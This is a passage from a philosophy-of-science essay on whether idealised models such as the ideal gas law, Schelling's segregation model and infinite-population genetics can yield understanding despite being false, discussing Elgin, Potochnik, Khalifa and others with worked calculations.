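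Sullivan and Khalifa answer that she gives no example of such a question, and that physicists could find out what would have been different by changing the numbers and solving the equations again. They suspect her of confusing understanding a phenomenon with the legibility of a model, which is how easily people can follow what the model means. They are right that the two differ, since many crackpot theories are perfectly legible. But they allow that a model may give scientists understanding only if those scientists find it legible, and they say that this wouldn't make legibility epistemically valuable. If nobody could follow the accurate version, it would be strange to call legibility a "convenience", because nobody could understand scarring without it.

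Sullivan and Khalifa have a better answer about the Modigliani–Miller theorem. Economists can get the same comparison from data, by measuring whether debt affects the value of real firms after controlling for other factors. Sullivan and Khalifa describe this statistical work as free of idealisation, which is too optimistic, since regressions usually assume, for example, that effects follow a simple mathematical form. Still, economists need data to know that real firms depart from the theorem. If firms had behaved as it states, the theorem would have been a realistic description rather than a baseline.

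The convenience view is weakest where nobody can remove the idealisations. Gases are an unusually favourable case, because physicists know how to add the omitted forces back term by term. *Deidealization* describes removing idealisations as both habitual and challenging in economics, where policymakers and citizens expect realistic models. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think the falsehoods have epistemic value. Elgin says that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models if she wanted to understand the patterns in population biology. A being with unlimited powers of calculation would not need a convenience, so Elgin must think that idealisations do something else.

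### Reading the model properly

Frigg and Nguyen don't think the falsehoods need justifying, because they deny that a model is false once we read it with the right key, the rule for converting its features into features of the target. They compare models to a car's wing mirror, which is often convex and so makes the cars behind look further away than they are. A driver who took the image literally might have an accident, but one who knows how to use the mirror forms true beliefs about the traffic. Students learn the keys to scientific models during their training. If they read an idealised model correctly, it gives them true beliefs too, so Frigg and Nguyen see no reason to abandon veritism.

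Shipbuilders, for example, tow a scale model through a tank of water to learn how much resistance the full-sized ship will meet. The water's viscosity affects a small hull disproportionately, so they can't just multiply the measured force by the scale. They convert it with a complicated formula, and nobody complains that the small hull misrepresents the large one. Frigg and Nguyen call such a formula a key, and they include keys in their account of what it takes for a model to represent something. The model must stand for its target and exemplify certain features, the key must pair those features with others, and the scientist must attribute at least one of these others to the target.

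With the right key, physicists who set the forces between molecules to zero claim only that the forces in the real gas are too weak to affect its pressure noticeably. Biologists who model a population as infinite claim that the real one is large enough for chance to have little effect. Flagging a factor as irrelevant, as Strevens describes, is then one key among many. It suits factors that a model sets to zero or infinity, but the shipbuilders' formula is a key that has nothing to do with irrelevance.

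Mäki also doubts that idealisations are as false as they look. Models leave out much of the truth and seem to contain falsehoods, Mäki observes, yet people expect good ones to provide true information about how things depend on one another. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, asks philosophers to be explicit about what an idealisation claims. Someone who calculates the fall of a cannonball "without air resistance" may mean only that the resistance is negligible, which is true of the cannonball but would be false of a feather. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, similarly proposes conditions that help to determine the content of hypotheses such as the ideal gas law, so that their idealisations don't make them false.

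Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation illustrates both the strength and the limit of this approach. Schelling placed two kinds of agent on a grid. An agent moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the grid is segregated. The model leaves out the cost of moving house and the laws that once enforced segregation in some American cities, including Baltimore. Frigg and Nguyen say that someone who applies the model to Chicago needn't claim that its residents can move for free. She claims only that even mild preferences about neighbours can produce widespread segregation in the city. Showing that such preferences did contribute to segregation in a particular city requires evidence. As Sullivan and Khalifa point out, Mäki himself says that Schelling did not supply it.

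The approach is least helpful for a model that has no established key. If people could choose the key after seeing the facts, they could make almost any model accurate. For the half-litre of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the rule "take a fifth off the ideal pressure" turns 49.9 bar into 39.9, which is almost exactly right. But using the rule would not teach anyone that molecules attract one another. So a key needs some justification beyond giving the right answer. Frigg and Nguyen say that finding the correct key can take a thorough study of the case, as it did with model ships. Until someone has done that study, scientists may be reasoning with a new model without knowing how to read it.

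Frigg and Nguyen add that giving up veritism would mean rebuilding large parts of philosophy, from the theory of evidence to the debate about whether we should believe scientific claims about things we cannot observe. Adopting a better account of how to read models would be a much smaller change, if it is enough to solve the problem. This is a sensible reason to try their approach first, although, as they admit, it doesn't show that they are right.

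### Truth in Elgin's own account

Truth already has a large role in Elgin's account, and some philosophers think it has the main one. Le Bihan (2019), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, argues that felicitous falsehoods have only instrumental value. They make it easier for a model to exemplify something, and so give people access to partial truths in the model. On this view, an inaccurate model is ultimately valuable because it is partly accurate. Le Bihan still gives falsehoods a larger epistemic role than Sullivan and Khalifa do, since helping people reach a truth counts as an epistemic service and not just a convenience.

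Le Bihan's reading fits what Elgin says about exemplification. Biologists learn from the predator-prey model because it shares a feature with the sea, where harvesting both species also favours the prey. The model's idealisations, such as insatiable predators and fractions of fish, help them to see this feature. But the reading fits less well with the rest of Elgin's theory, where she includes idealisations in the network of commitments that a person endorses and explicitly calls understanding non-factive. Le Bihan's proposal is more persuasive as advice about which parts of the theory to keep than as a report of Elgin's own view.

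Nawar instead argues that Elgin's examples would not refute veritism even if she were right about many of them. He defines veritism as the view that some state that requires truth, such as knowledge or true belief, is the fundamental epistemic value and the proper goal of belief. He then offers several defences of veritism, so the view could survive if one of them failed.

The most ambitious claim is that a better truth can replace any false idealisation. A physicist can accept that the size of gas molecules doesn't matter at low pressures and high temperatures, instead of accepting that they have no size. Elgin objects to such replacements by drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's point that listeners expect speakers to mention only what is relevant. If a teacher says that Snell's law holds for materials with the same optical properties in every direction, her pupils may assume that it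 is useless for anything else. If she writes out the whole virial equation, they may assume that every term matters. Nawar replies that she can simply add that the law is a good rule of thumb for other materials. He also notes that these assumptions arise in conversation, whereas understanding depends on what a person has grasped. That seems decisive against this objection, since a physicist working alone is not misleading anybody.

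Nawar also observes that chemists often describe the ideal gas law as a limiting law, which gases obey more and more closely as their pressure falls towards zero. Read this way, the law is true of real gases. The virial equation shows why, since every term after the 1 shrinks as the volume grows.

Elgin can still say that the physicist needs the plain equation for her calculations. Nawar's next defence allows for this, using Elgin's own distinction between acceptance and belief. Veritists object to believing falsehoods, but they have no reason to object to someone who accepts PV = nRT as a premise, knows it is not strictly true, and uses it to reach true beliefs about a gas.

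Nawar's last defence is that veritists can find value in falsehoods without changing their view of what is valuable for its own sake. The Shard, a tower in London, is 310 metres high, so the belief that it is 305 metres high is false. But that belief has many true consequences, such as that the tower is over 300 metres high, and it is better than many other mistakes. He admits that veritists must explain what makes one falsehood closer to the truth than another, and that the existing accounts face serious objections.

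These defences protect veritism in Nawar's sense, but they don't all protect the claim that understanding requires truth. The last two allow that a person's understanding could include falsehoods, and a veritist could still value that understanding because it leads to true beliefs. Rice defends the stronger claim that understanding itself can be factive even though the best models are inaccurate throughout.

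### What both sides accept

The two sides now agree on much, as Potochnik acknowledges. Both accept that idealisations are valuable to scientists trying to explain things, and Lawler even accepts that some of them help by being false. Both also accept that an explanation must be accurate in some respect to give anyone understanding. Potochnik requires idealised representations to be approximately true, and Elgin requires the whole network to answer to the facts. Potochnik and Elgin can therefore agree with Khalifa that the physicist understands why the heated gas pressed harder on its container, and that Pritchard's man does not understand why his house burnt down. The two sides disagree about whether the physicist's false assumptions are part of what she understands, and whether their contribution is epistemic or only practical.

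## Do idealisations help because they are false?

The assumption that gas molecules exert no forces on one another is false, but it is also simple, easy to calculate with, and causes little error when the gas is thin. Physicists find it useful, but that doesn't show which of these features makes it useful. Potochnik and Elgin think its falsity contributes to understanding. Their opponents think the contribution comes from a related truth, such as the fact that the forces hardly affect the pressure. To decide between them, we need cases in which an assumption is false but lacks the other features, or has them without being false.

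### Misrepresenting something informatively

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik starts from the point that an explanation must be able to produce understanding in somebody, so accuracy alone is not enough. A falsehood can't make an explanation more accurate, but it can remove details that would hide the pattern a person is asking about.

An opponent could accept this and say that the falsehood is only a preparatory step. Potochnik replies that an idealisation also has content. Game-theory models of cooperation, such as the one for vampire bats, need some rule for how strategies pass from one generation to the next, since without one there is nothing to calculate. Biologists assume that each strategy spreads in proportion to its success, whatever the animals' genetics. This assumption represents the animals as simpler than they are, but Potochnik considers it informative because it conveys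 that their real system of inheritance does not stop them from fitting the pattern.

Potochnik's view is close to Strevens's view that idealisations flag what makes no difference, but hers is weaker. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she says that understanding can benefit from idealising even difference-makers, if they are unimportant to the researchers' immediate interests. For example, wild vampire bats share more food with relatives, so kinship makes a difference to who gets fed. A biologist who treated the bats as unrelated in order to study reciprocity would be wrong to flag kinship as irrelevant. She could still be right that kinship doesn't prevent the bats from reciprocating.

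The message can also be false, as it would be for sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Where malaria is common, those with one copy do best. If the most successful type produced more of its own type, everyone would end up with one copy. But when two such people have children, on average only half the children have one copy, while a quarter have two and a quarter have none. Inheritance does interfere in this case, so a biologist who ignored it would get the wrong result.

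The simple rule of inheritance is false of both bats and people, but it is informative only where what it conveys is true. A veritist can therefore say that biologists understand cooperation through this truth. Potochnik's claim that idealisations have content makes this reply easier by identifying the truth the veritist needs.

### Three facts about scientific explanations

Potochnik doesn't claim to have shown that veritism is impossible to maintain. She argues that it leaves three facts about science unexplained, and that we can explain them if departures from the truth have value:

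1. Scientists keep idealised explanations when more accurate ones are available.
2. They often have several explanations of one phenomenon and do not try to merge them.
3. Their explanations reflect the questions they chose to ask.

Veritists can draw a reply from Khalifa's *Understanding, Truth, and Epistemic Goals* (2020), which argues that we can account for the value of scientific understanding even if science's only epistemic goal is to find true answers to relevant questions. An idealisation is then a false answer to an irrelevant question. Physicists who derive the ideal gas law are asking why it holds for thin gases, not whether molecules interact, and the false assumption that molecules do not interact helps them find the true answer.

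Potochnik's example of the first fact is evolutionary ecology, where biologists keep developing game-theory models although they could use models with more accurate genetics. She argues that if truth were the aim, they should remove the falsehoods whenever they can. Khalifa can answer that nobody needs to correct an answer to an irrelevant question. This explains why biologists may leave the idealisation in, but Potochnik also says that taking it out can make the explanation worse. A model with the genetics of one species no longer shows the pattern of cooperation that bacteria and governments share. Khalifa can answer this too, because he counts "What do these cases have in common?" as a question that scientists may want answered. The detailed model doesn't answer it, so a biologist who switches to that model is answering a different question.

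The second fact is easier for a veritist to explain. Potochnik says that a science aiming at truth should work towards a single, integrated account. But one biologist may want to know why cooperation is advantageous, while another wants to know how the genes for it spread. Both questions can have true answers, and neither biologist needs the other's answer.

Potochnik illustrates the third fact with birds. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle early in areas burned by wildfire, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. A researcher could ask how changing access to resources draws the western bluebirds in, why some of them stay behind, why they are so aggressive, or whether the two species interbreed. Each question calls for different idealisations. In *Perspectives, Questions, and Epistemic Value*, Khalifa and Millson (2019) give the veritist reply that a question's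 relevance depends on the inquirer's interests, social role and background assumptions. Researchers' interests therefore affect which truths they look for, but not what is true.

The second and third facts give Potochnik little support, because they would hold even in a science without idealisations. A road map and a geological map of the same county differ because their makers had different questions, and both can be accurate. The first fact is better evidence because it shows that scientists sometimes prefer a false assumption to a more accurate one, though they might do so because it is simpler.

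### Adding the truth back to a gas

Gases are a good place to look for the effect of falsity, because physicists can correct the false assumption one step at a time. They do this with the virial equation, PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …, where D/V³ corrects for groups of four molecules as the earlier terms do for pairs and threes. The later terms matter more as the gas gets denser. Halving the volume makes a molecule about twice as likely to have one other molecule close by, and about four times as likely to have two. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, with coefficients from the van der Waals constants, the equation gives these pressures:

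| Terms included | 25 litres | 0.5 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9977 bar | 49.89 bar |
| 1 + B/V | 0.9936 bar | 39.59 bar |
| 1 + B/V + C/V² | 0.9936 bar | 39.95 bar |
| 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ | 0.9936 bar | 39.98 bar |

The correction for pairs is small in the large container, and the later ones are too small to notice. In the small container, the correction for pairs removes most of the error and each later term removes a little more. Adding terms works only while the gas is thin enough for successive terms to shrink. In a tenth of a litre, B/V is about −1.03, so the first two terms give a negative pressure.

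The most careful argument from the gas law to the conclusion that understanding can rest on falsehoods comes from Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*. Khalifa is one of the four authors, although he has since rejected part of the argument. They say that understanding is non-factive if at least one assumption meets three conditions:

1. Falsehood: the assumption is false.
2. Provision: accepting it provides understanding of something.
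3. Parity: neither dropping it nor accepting something more accurate instead would provide better understanding.

They complain that Elgin conflates what is understood with what provides the understanding. In their example, physicists understand the ideal gas law through its derivation from statistical mechanics. The law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and the false assumption about molecules belongs to the derivation. So a critic who shows that the law is approximately true of real gases hasn't shown that the assumption is approximately true.

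The assumption clearly meets the first condition. It even conflicts with the rest of the derivation, because a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to settle into equilibrium and have a definite temperature. For the second condition, Doyle and colleagues list four benefits: the assumption makes the calculation easier, shows that the forces are irrelevant to the law, helps explain the law, and suggests models of other systems.

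The third condition requires only that the idealised derivation provide at least as much understanding as the more accurate one. If physicists drop the assumption and put nothing in its place, they cannot derive the law. If they use the virial equation instead, they have to calculate more, but they can see why the forces stop mattering in a thin gas. The shorter derivation makes it more obvious that the forces don't matter. Doyle and colleagues think these advantages roughly balance, so the condition is met.

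Doyle and colleagues add that the virial route needs its own idealisation, the thermodynamic limit, in which the volume and the number of molecules grow to infinity while the density stays the same. This limit can't be what removes the corrections, because they shrink as the density falls. Two moles of carbon dioxide in one litre have the same density as one mole in half a litre, and the interactions lower the pressure by a fifth in both cases. Physicists do use the limit earlier, to derive the virial equation without worrying about the walls of the container, so the accurate route may still involve an idealisation. Norton, whom Doyle and colleagues cite, denies that this use of the limit is an idealisation.

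Doyle and colleagues also ask why scientists keep devising other equations for gases if the virial equation is the most accurate. One of their examples, the Redlich–Kwong equation, has constants fitted to each gas's critical point, the temperature and pressure beyond which gas and liquid are no longer distinct. But the virial equation works badly for dense gases, so scientists may use another equation for them because it is more accurate.

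The argument for a draw depends on counting easier calculation and greater obviousness as parts of understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa note in their joint paper that Khalifa no longer thinks either has instrumental epistemic value. If neither counts, the virial derivation seems better, because it shows both when the false assumption will work and when it will fail. A footnote in the published version of *Non-factive Understanding* says that some of the paper's authors reject its arguments, though all consider them the best arguments for non-factivism based on the ideal gas law.

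Even a successful argument that a false assumption can be as good as a more accurate one would not show that its falsity makes it better, which is what Potochnik and Elgin want to show. Doyle and colleagues also think their conclusion is compatible with the view that only true belief has fundamental epistemic value, since the falsehood could be valuable as a means to true beliefs.

### Falsity or brevity?

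Elgin thinks the simpler equation is sometimes better than the virial equation because extra accuracy can hinder understanding. Nawar objected that her argument from Grice applies only to conversation. Elgin's 2022 article contains an answer. She holds that Grice's maxim against giving more information than the purpose requires is good advice for speakers because people understand the relations between relevant factors better when the irrelevant ones are left out. Even a physicist working alone could lose track of how temperature affects pressure in the virial equation, where B, C and D all vary with temperature too.

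This is plausible, but it is a reason to be brief, and people can leave things out without saying anything false. For example, "In a thin gas, PV is very nearly nRT" is short and true, and it spares the physicist the same distractions. Elgin herself says that a model that only omitted things would not deserve to be called a falsehood, since every representation omits something.

Potochnik's example of inheritance is harder to deal with in this way, because the calculation needs some rule of inheritance and the true rule for bats is complicated, so any simple model of the bats must include a false assumption. But we can apply the same model to bacteria that reproduce by dividing, whose offspring nearly always inherit the parent's strategy unchanged. The assumption about inheritance is then almost true, and the model shows just as clearly how cooperation can be advantageous. If the assumption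 helped because it was false, the model should be less enlightening about the bacteria than about the bats. The assumption seems instead to help because it is simple, and to be false of bats because their inheritance is complicated.

Potochnik could say that this is all she needs. The true rule would hide the pattern in the bats, so biologists do better with a false one. She is right about that, so replacing a falsehood with a truth does not always improve an explanation. But biologists then accept the falsity to get a simpler rule, and the falsity is not a further benefit.

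A model's falsity is more plausibly what helps when scientists use the model as a baseline, as economists do with the market without taxes. They learn from how real firms differ from the model, and if the model were true of those firms, there would be no difference to learn from. Sometimes a real case can be the baseline instead. A physicist who wants to know how much the forces matter in the half-litre container could compare it with the 25-litre one, where the same gas is nearly ideal. But no real market is free of every tax and transaction cost, so economists who want that baseline have to imagine it.

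### True explanations by luck

If false models help by leading people to truths, then any model that leads to the right truths might seem to give understanding. Spagnesi (2025), in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, calls this idea the derivation thesis and finds versions of it in Lawler, Rice, Pincock and others. In its simple form, the thesis is that a genuine scientific model allows people to derive true information. This is too weak, because a model that produced one correct prediction would qualify. Spagnesi's generalised form requires true explanatory information about how one thing depends on another.

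Spagnesi then imagines a community that explains human behaviour by astrology and, by a fluke, gets the explanations right. For example, its charts might lead people to say, correctly, that a man is short-tempered because he sleeps badly. They have derived a true explanation from a false model, as physicists do with the ideal gas. Spagnesi denies that they understand the man's behaviour, because the charts could just as easily have led them to a wrong explanation. He compares the community to a man in another of Pritchard's stories about a house fire. The man asks a partygoer dressed as a fireman what happened, and the partygoer guesses, correctly, that the wiring was faulty. Unlike the man who blames an arsonist, he has the right explanation, but only by luck.

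If Spagnesi is right, deriving a true explanation is not sufficient for understanding, though it may still be necessary, as he believes. The case is no special problem for Khalifa, who already requires people to compare an explanation with its rivals. It does not favour Potochnik either, since people could also find a real causal pattern by luck.

Some philosophers, including Kvanvig, think that understanding is compatible with luck. The astrologers could use what they have learnt, for example by predicting that the man's temper will improve if he sleeps better, so perhaps they do understand why he is short-tempered. It is much less plausible that they understand human behaviour as a subject, because they cannot tell when their charts will be wrong.

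Spagnesi proposes that scientists avoid this kind of luck by using a model as a norm, a standard with which they systematically compare real cases. For gases they can use the ratio PV/nRT, which is always 1 in an ideal gas. In nitrogen at 298 kelvin it stays fairly close to 1 below about 200 bar, but at 173 kelvin it falls well below 1, because attraction has more effect on slower molecules. Physicists look for explanations of such deviations from 1. They need to compare many cases because two errors can cancel in a single case, as they do in the carbon dioxide at 1,000 kelvin.

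On this proposal, scientists learn from the ways in which a model is false, as they do with a baseline. But checking the model is what protects them against luck. Astrologers could check their charts in the same way, and Spagnesi accepts that if the charts then yielded true explanations, they would count as a successful model. Scientists also have to interpret the deviations. Physicists can tell from a ratio of 0.8 that the ideal gas law has left something out, but they need a theory of molecules, and evidence for it, to say what.

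### What "explanation" means, and what would separate the views

Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". For Pincock, only true propositions can be part of an explanation. Potochnik uses the word for a representation that must produce understanding in an audience. "The molecules do not interact" is false, so it can't be part of an explanation in Pincock's sense, however much it helps, but it can be part of one in Potochnik's. No discovery about gases would settle which use is correct.

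Everyday usage favours Pincock, since it sounds absurd to say that a house burnt down because of faulty wiring although the wiring was fine. Doyle and colleagues reply that scientists may use "explains" differently from other people, because only scientists regularly explain things with idealisations. Khalifa, who co-authored that reply, suggested within about a year that such statements are about what would explain something if it were true. On that reading, the physicist means that if molecules did not interact, this would explain why PV equals nRT. The two proposals interpret the physicist's statement differently but involve the same physics.

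We can ask instead whether a more accurate account could always replace an idealised one without loss of understanding. Doyle and colleagues offer liquid helium as a case where it could not. If physicists treat the atoms of helium-4 as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles, they can predict that the helium will change into a new state at 3.3 kelvin. The real liquid becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin, so the predicted temperature is about 50% too high. The atoms in the liquid also interact strongly, so the assumption is not even approximately true. Yet it correctly predicts that there is a transition, which Doyle and colleagues say does not follow from a de-idealised account.

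If they were right about that, Sullivan and Khalifa could not say that the falsehood was only a convenience. But computer simulations that include the forces between helium atoms also produce the transition, at close to the measured temperature. Khalifa can therefore treat the simple model as a rough version of the accurate one. Potochnik can reply that someone who had only the simulations' output might not see why helium behaves this way.

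A teaching experiment could test that reply. One group of students would learn the idealised model. A second would learn the accurate account and use a computer for the calculations. A third would learn a short, true summary of what the idealised model shows, without the false assumption. All three would then try to explain cases they had not seen before. If the second group did as well as the first, the idealisation would look like a convenience. If the first and third groups did equally well, and better than the second, the benefit would come from brevity. Potochnik and Elgin would have their strongest evidence if the first group did better than both of the others. Sullivan and Khalifa might still say that those students merely had a more legible model, but they would then have to show why the ability to explain new cases is not an epistemic benefit.

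## Where Elgin and Potochnik disagree

Elgin and Potochnik make much the same case against veritism, but they disagree about whether the models a scientist accepts have to fit together, which factors a model may falsify, and why anyone needs idealised models.

### Models that contradict one another

Elgin judges a claim by whether it belongs to a network in reflective equilibrium, whose parts support one another. Potochnik objects that idealised models of the same thing regularly contradict one another, and that scientists design them that way. For example, a physicist who switches from PV = nRT to the van der Waals equation stops assuming that there are no forces between molecules and starts assuming that there are. In *True Enough*, Elgin asks for commitments that are consistent with one another and with whatever else a person endorses on reflection. That seems to force the physicist to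 give up one of the equations, although both are among the falsehoods Elgin set out to defend. Potochnik concludes that we should stop expecting scientific representations to cohere, and thinks science gives us only piecemeal views of different causal patterns.

The two models of the atomic nucleus in Elgin's 2022 article are a harder case than the gas equations, because neither is a refinement of the other. In the liquid-drop model, the protons and neutrons behave like the molecules in a drop of water. According to Berkeley Lab, physicists use it to describe a nucleus by the properties of a liquid, such as its surface energy and how far it can be compressed. In the shell model, each proton or neutron moves in its own orbit. Elgin calls this treating the nucleus as a "rigid shell", which is misleading because the model contains no hard casing. Its shells are groups of orbits with similar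 energies, like the electron shells of an atom.

The models do contradict each other, though. According to The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *nucleus, in physics*, the liquid-drop model assumes forces strong enough to restrict the particles' movement considerably, whereas in the shell model the particles move freely enough to complete orbits. Physicists use the drop model to explain fission and scattering, and the shell model to explain nuclear decay and what happens when a single particle gains energy, according to *Models of the Nucleus*. A heavy nucleus can split much as a drop does, by stretching until it pinches in two. But the drop model doesn't explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable, which the shell model explains by the fact that those numbers complete a shell.

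Elgin says that models are relative to contexts and purposes, and that a physicist should ask which of the drop and shell models, if either, suits her present purpose. Potochnik agrees, but objects that Elgin's demand for consistency leaves no room for this view. Elgin's replies to her critics are more helpful here. Because acceptance is a policy, Elgin says, "mutually inconsistent commitments need not clash". A physicist can follow one policy of relying on the drop model for questions about fission and another of relying on the shell model for questions about stability, just as a driver can keep left in Britain and right in France.

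On this reply, policies must be consistent, but the models' contents need not be. This lets us keep both models, but it changes which claims are tested against the network. "The nucleus is a drop" no longer has to agree with "the particles move in orbits". Instead, claims like "the drop model is reliable about fission" have to agree with the rest of physics, and these can be literally true. A veritist would say that such truths are what the physicist understands. Potochnik would say that knowing them is knowing which patterns the nucleus embodies.

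Elgin might try to avoid this by treating the study of fission and the study of stability as separate accounts, each consistent on its own. Baumberger and Brun develop a version of her theory in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that supports this reply. They point out that an account in Elgin's sense includes goals and standards as well as claims about the subject. For example, someone who wants to understand the basic mechanisms of segregation should prefer a simple model that applies to many places, while someone who wants to predict segregation in one area needs a detailed model. But Baumberger and Brun also say that justification ultimately involves all of a person's commitments. The same physicist may study both fission and stability, so Elgin still needs the limits on acceptance.

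Elgin's emphasis on coherence fits some of the history. In the 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson developed the collective model, which, as Berkeley Lab describes it, adds rotations and vibrations of the whole nucleus to the shell model. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia reports various attempts to combine the best features of the drop and shell models, with partial success. These attempts would be hard to explain if physicists had no interest in coherence. Potochnik can answer that physicists also kept the separate models. Inglis (1969), in *Nuclear models*, lists the droplet, two kinds of shell and "infinite nuclear matter", and calls each a simplification that can be useful in appropriate circumstances. Both facts suggest a weaker demand than consistency. When two successful models contradict each other, scientists have a reason to find out why each works where it does, but they don't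 have to discard either in the meantime.

### Which factors a model may falsify

Potochnik also objects that Elgin's test doesn't set different standards for different assumptions. In the predator-prey model, she says, it doesn't matter how false the assumption of limitless predator appetites is, but the prey must multiply roughly exponentially when there are no predators. Elgin can reply that people should know whether they are accepting a claim as true or as a felicitous falsehood. This requirement separates truths from falsehoods, but it doesn't limit how false an assumption may be. Potochnik's claim about the prey, however, doesn't hold for every question. In the version of the model with limited food, the cycles died away but harvesting still favoured the prey, so the assumption has to be roughly accurate for a question about the cycles but not for one about harvesting.

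Potochnik's criterion allows for this. She writes that a posit, meaning anything a representation states or assumes, "is epistemically acceptable when its divergence from truth is insignificant". Whether the divergence is insignificant depends on the posit's role in the representation and the representation's epistemic purpose. Potochnik credits Elgin with the point about roles. For example, a physicist may assume that gas molecules don't interact, but she may not assert it as a central claim of her theory of gases. Potochnik also grants that Elgin's 2004 article made acceptability depend on purposes, but thinks the 2017 book replaced this idea with reflective equilibrium. Since Elgin's 2022 article again makes models relative to purposes, the two now seem to agree on most of the criterion.

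An example Potochnik takes from Bokulich shows why both considerations matter. When atoms in a strong magnetic field absorb light, the amount they absorb rises and falls in a regular way as the energy of the light changes. Closed orbit theory explains this using the orbits on which an electron would leave the nucleus and return to it if electrons obeyed classical mechanics. Physicists long ago rejected the claim that electrons follow orbits. Potochnik says the orbits are acceptable in closed orbit theory because they are an idealisation there, not a claim, and because the aim is to understand one strange effect. They would be unsuitable, even as an idealisation, in an explanation of how electrons move within atoms.

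This example also shows that "insignificant" can't mean "small". Electrons have no orbits, so a model that gives them orbits isn't just slightly wrong about where they are. Only the error in the predicted absorption could be small, and physicists can find that error by comparing the prediction with measurements or with a full quantum calculation. Scientists can therefore use the criterion to identify which error matters for their question, but they still have to find out how large it is.

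We can calculate the error introduced by assuming an infinite population. Suppose a gene has two variants, and the favoured one makes up a share p of the copies in the population. Each copy of it increases an animal's expected number of offspring by about 2%, so the strength of selection, s, is 0.02. Selection then raises p by about sp(1 − p) per generation, which is 0.005 when p is 0.5.

Chance also changes p, because the genes of each generation are in effect a random sample of the genes of the one before. Biologists call this genetic drift. In a population of N animals with two copies of the gene each, the standard deviation of the change in one generation is

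√(p(1 − p)/2N)

With p at 0.5, this is 0.05 for 50 animals and about 0.00035 for a million. To see what happens in the long run, we can use a formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962. The probability that the favoured variant eventually replaces the other one is approximately

(1 − e^(−4Nsp))/(1 − e^(−4Ns))

| | 50 animals | 1,000,000 animals | Infinite-population equation |
|---|---|---|---|
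| Rise due to selection in one generation, from p = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Typical change due to chance in one generation, from p = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Probability of eventual takeover, from p = 0.5 | 88% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Probability of eventual takeover, from a single copy | 4% | 4% | 100% |

A biologist who wants to know what selection contributes in one generation can assume an infinite population whether the real one has 50 animals or a million, because the contribution is the same. If she wants to explain why the favoured variant became more common from one generation to the next, the assumption is acceptable only for the million. Among 50 animals, chance typically changes the variant's frequency ten times as much as selection does, and the variant has about a 42% chance of becoming rarer. If she asks instead why the variant eventually took over among the 50,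 having started at a frequency of one half, the assumption gives roughly the right explanation. Selection raised the variant's chance of taking over from 50% to 88%, and the infinite-population equation exaggerates this by making the takeover certain.

The last row shows that assuming an infinite population isn't always safe, even when the real population is large. A new mutation starts as a single copy, so even with its 2% advantage, it has a 96% chance of disappearing from a population of a million animals. A biologist who assumed an infinite population could not explain why most useful mutations vanish.

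Potochnik says that when the aim is to understand selection's role, it is usually best to assume an infinite population, even if drift affected the outcome, as long as drift did not swamp selection. The calculation supports her, but whether drift has swamped selection depends on the period the biologist is asking about. Among the 50 animals, drift swamps selection over one generation but not over the whole history of the variant.

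Drift makes a real difference to those 50 animals, and Potochnik thinks that she and Elgin disagree about such cases. On her reading, Elgin agrees with Strevens that scientists may idealise only factors that make no difference. Elgin does say that a modeller has to recognise which factors are difference-makers, but she adds "for the question one is investigating". She also says that drift is always present, but that it is appropriate to represent a population as infinite if one wants to know how gene variants would redistribute without drift. So in this case she allows the same assumption as Potochnik. Elgin would say that drift makes no difference to the question, while Potochnik would say that it makes a difference to the animals but is not what the question is about. Potochnik's wording is clearer, because it doesn't suggest that drift had no effect.

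They might still disagree about why the variant took over among the 50, since that is an actual outcome that drift could have reversed. Potochnik's criterion allows the biologist to explain the outcome by selection alone. Elgin could accept that explanation only by treating a 12% chance of the opposite outcome as negligible.

### Whether a mind without limits would need idealisations

Potochnik traces idealisation to the mismatch between limited human minds and a complicated world. Elgin accepts the mismatch, but she thinks this explanation makes models sound like crutches. She prefers to compare them with instruments such as the telescope, which lets people see what nobody could see unaided, whereas glasses correct a defect. She realises that someone might say telescopes are valuable only because our eyes are weak, so she turns to calculus. Newton invented it so that physicists could work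 out things they otherwise could not, such as the speed of an accelerating object at an instant, and nobody thinks of it as a crutch to be discarded once science is finished.

This is a little unfair to Potochnik, who calls idealisations "full participants" in scientific success and denies that they are a first step for scientists to improve on later. The comparison with calculus is also beside the point, because the theorems of calculus are true. Even if every possible mind would find them useful, it wouldn't follow that every mind would find false assumptions useful. Elgin needs an example in which a mind without our limits would still do well to use a falsehood. She claims that there are such examples in population biology and, in her abstract on models, in fluid dynamics.

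Both philosophers discuss how a drop of water forms at a tap. As the drop pulls away, the thin neck connecting it to the water above narrows until it breaks. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids, are very hard to solve for a surface that keeps changing shape. But just before the break the neck is much longer than it is wide, so physicists can treat it as a line and track only position along it. They can also ignore gravity and the size of the drop and the tap. The simplified equations show why different liquids, dripping in many different circumstances, have the same shape at the point where they break.

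Potochnik uses the example to show how much these idealisations simplify a problem that would otherwise be too complicated for us. Elgin replies that even someone who could do the whole calculation would miss some of what the model reveals. The calculation would give them the changing shape of one drop from one tap, with gravity and everything else included, but it would not show them that gravity is irrelevant or that other liquids follow the same pattern.

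That may be true of someone who calculates a single drop and stops there, but an omniscient being could find out that gravity is irrelevant by comparing forces. Suppose the neck is 1 millimetre long and has a radius of 0.1 millimetres. Surface tension squeezes the water in it with a pressure of about 720 pascals, while the weight of the water adds less than 10 pascals from top to bottom. When the neck is a tenth as long and a tenth as wide, surface tension contributes about 7,200 pascals and gravity about 1. The being would see that gravity matters less as the neck narrows, without having to assume that there is no gravity.

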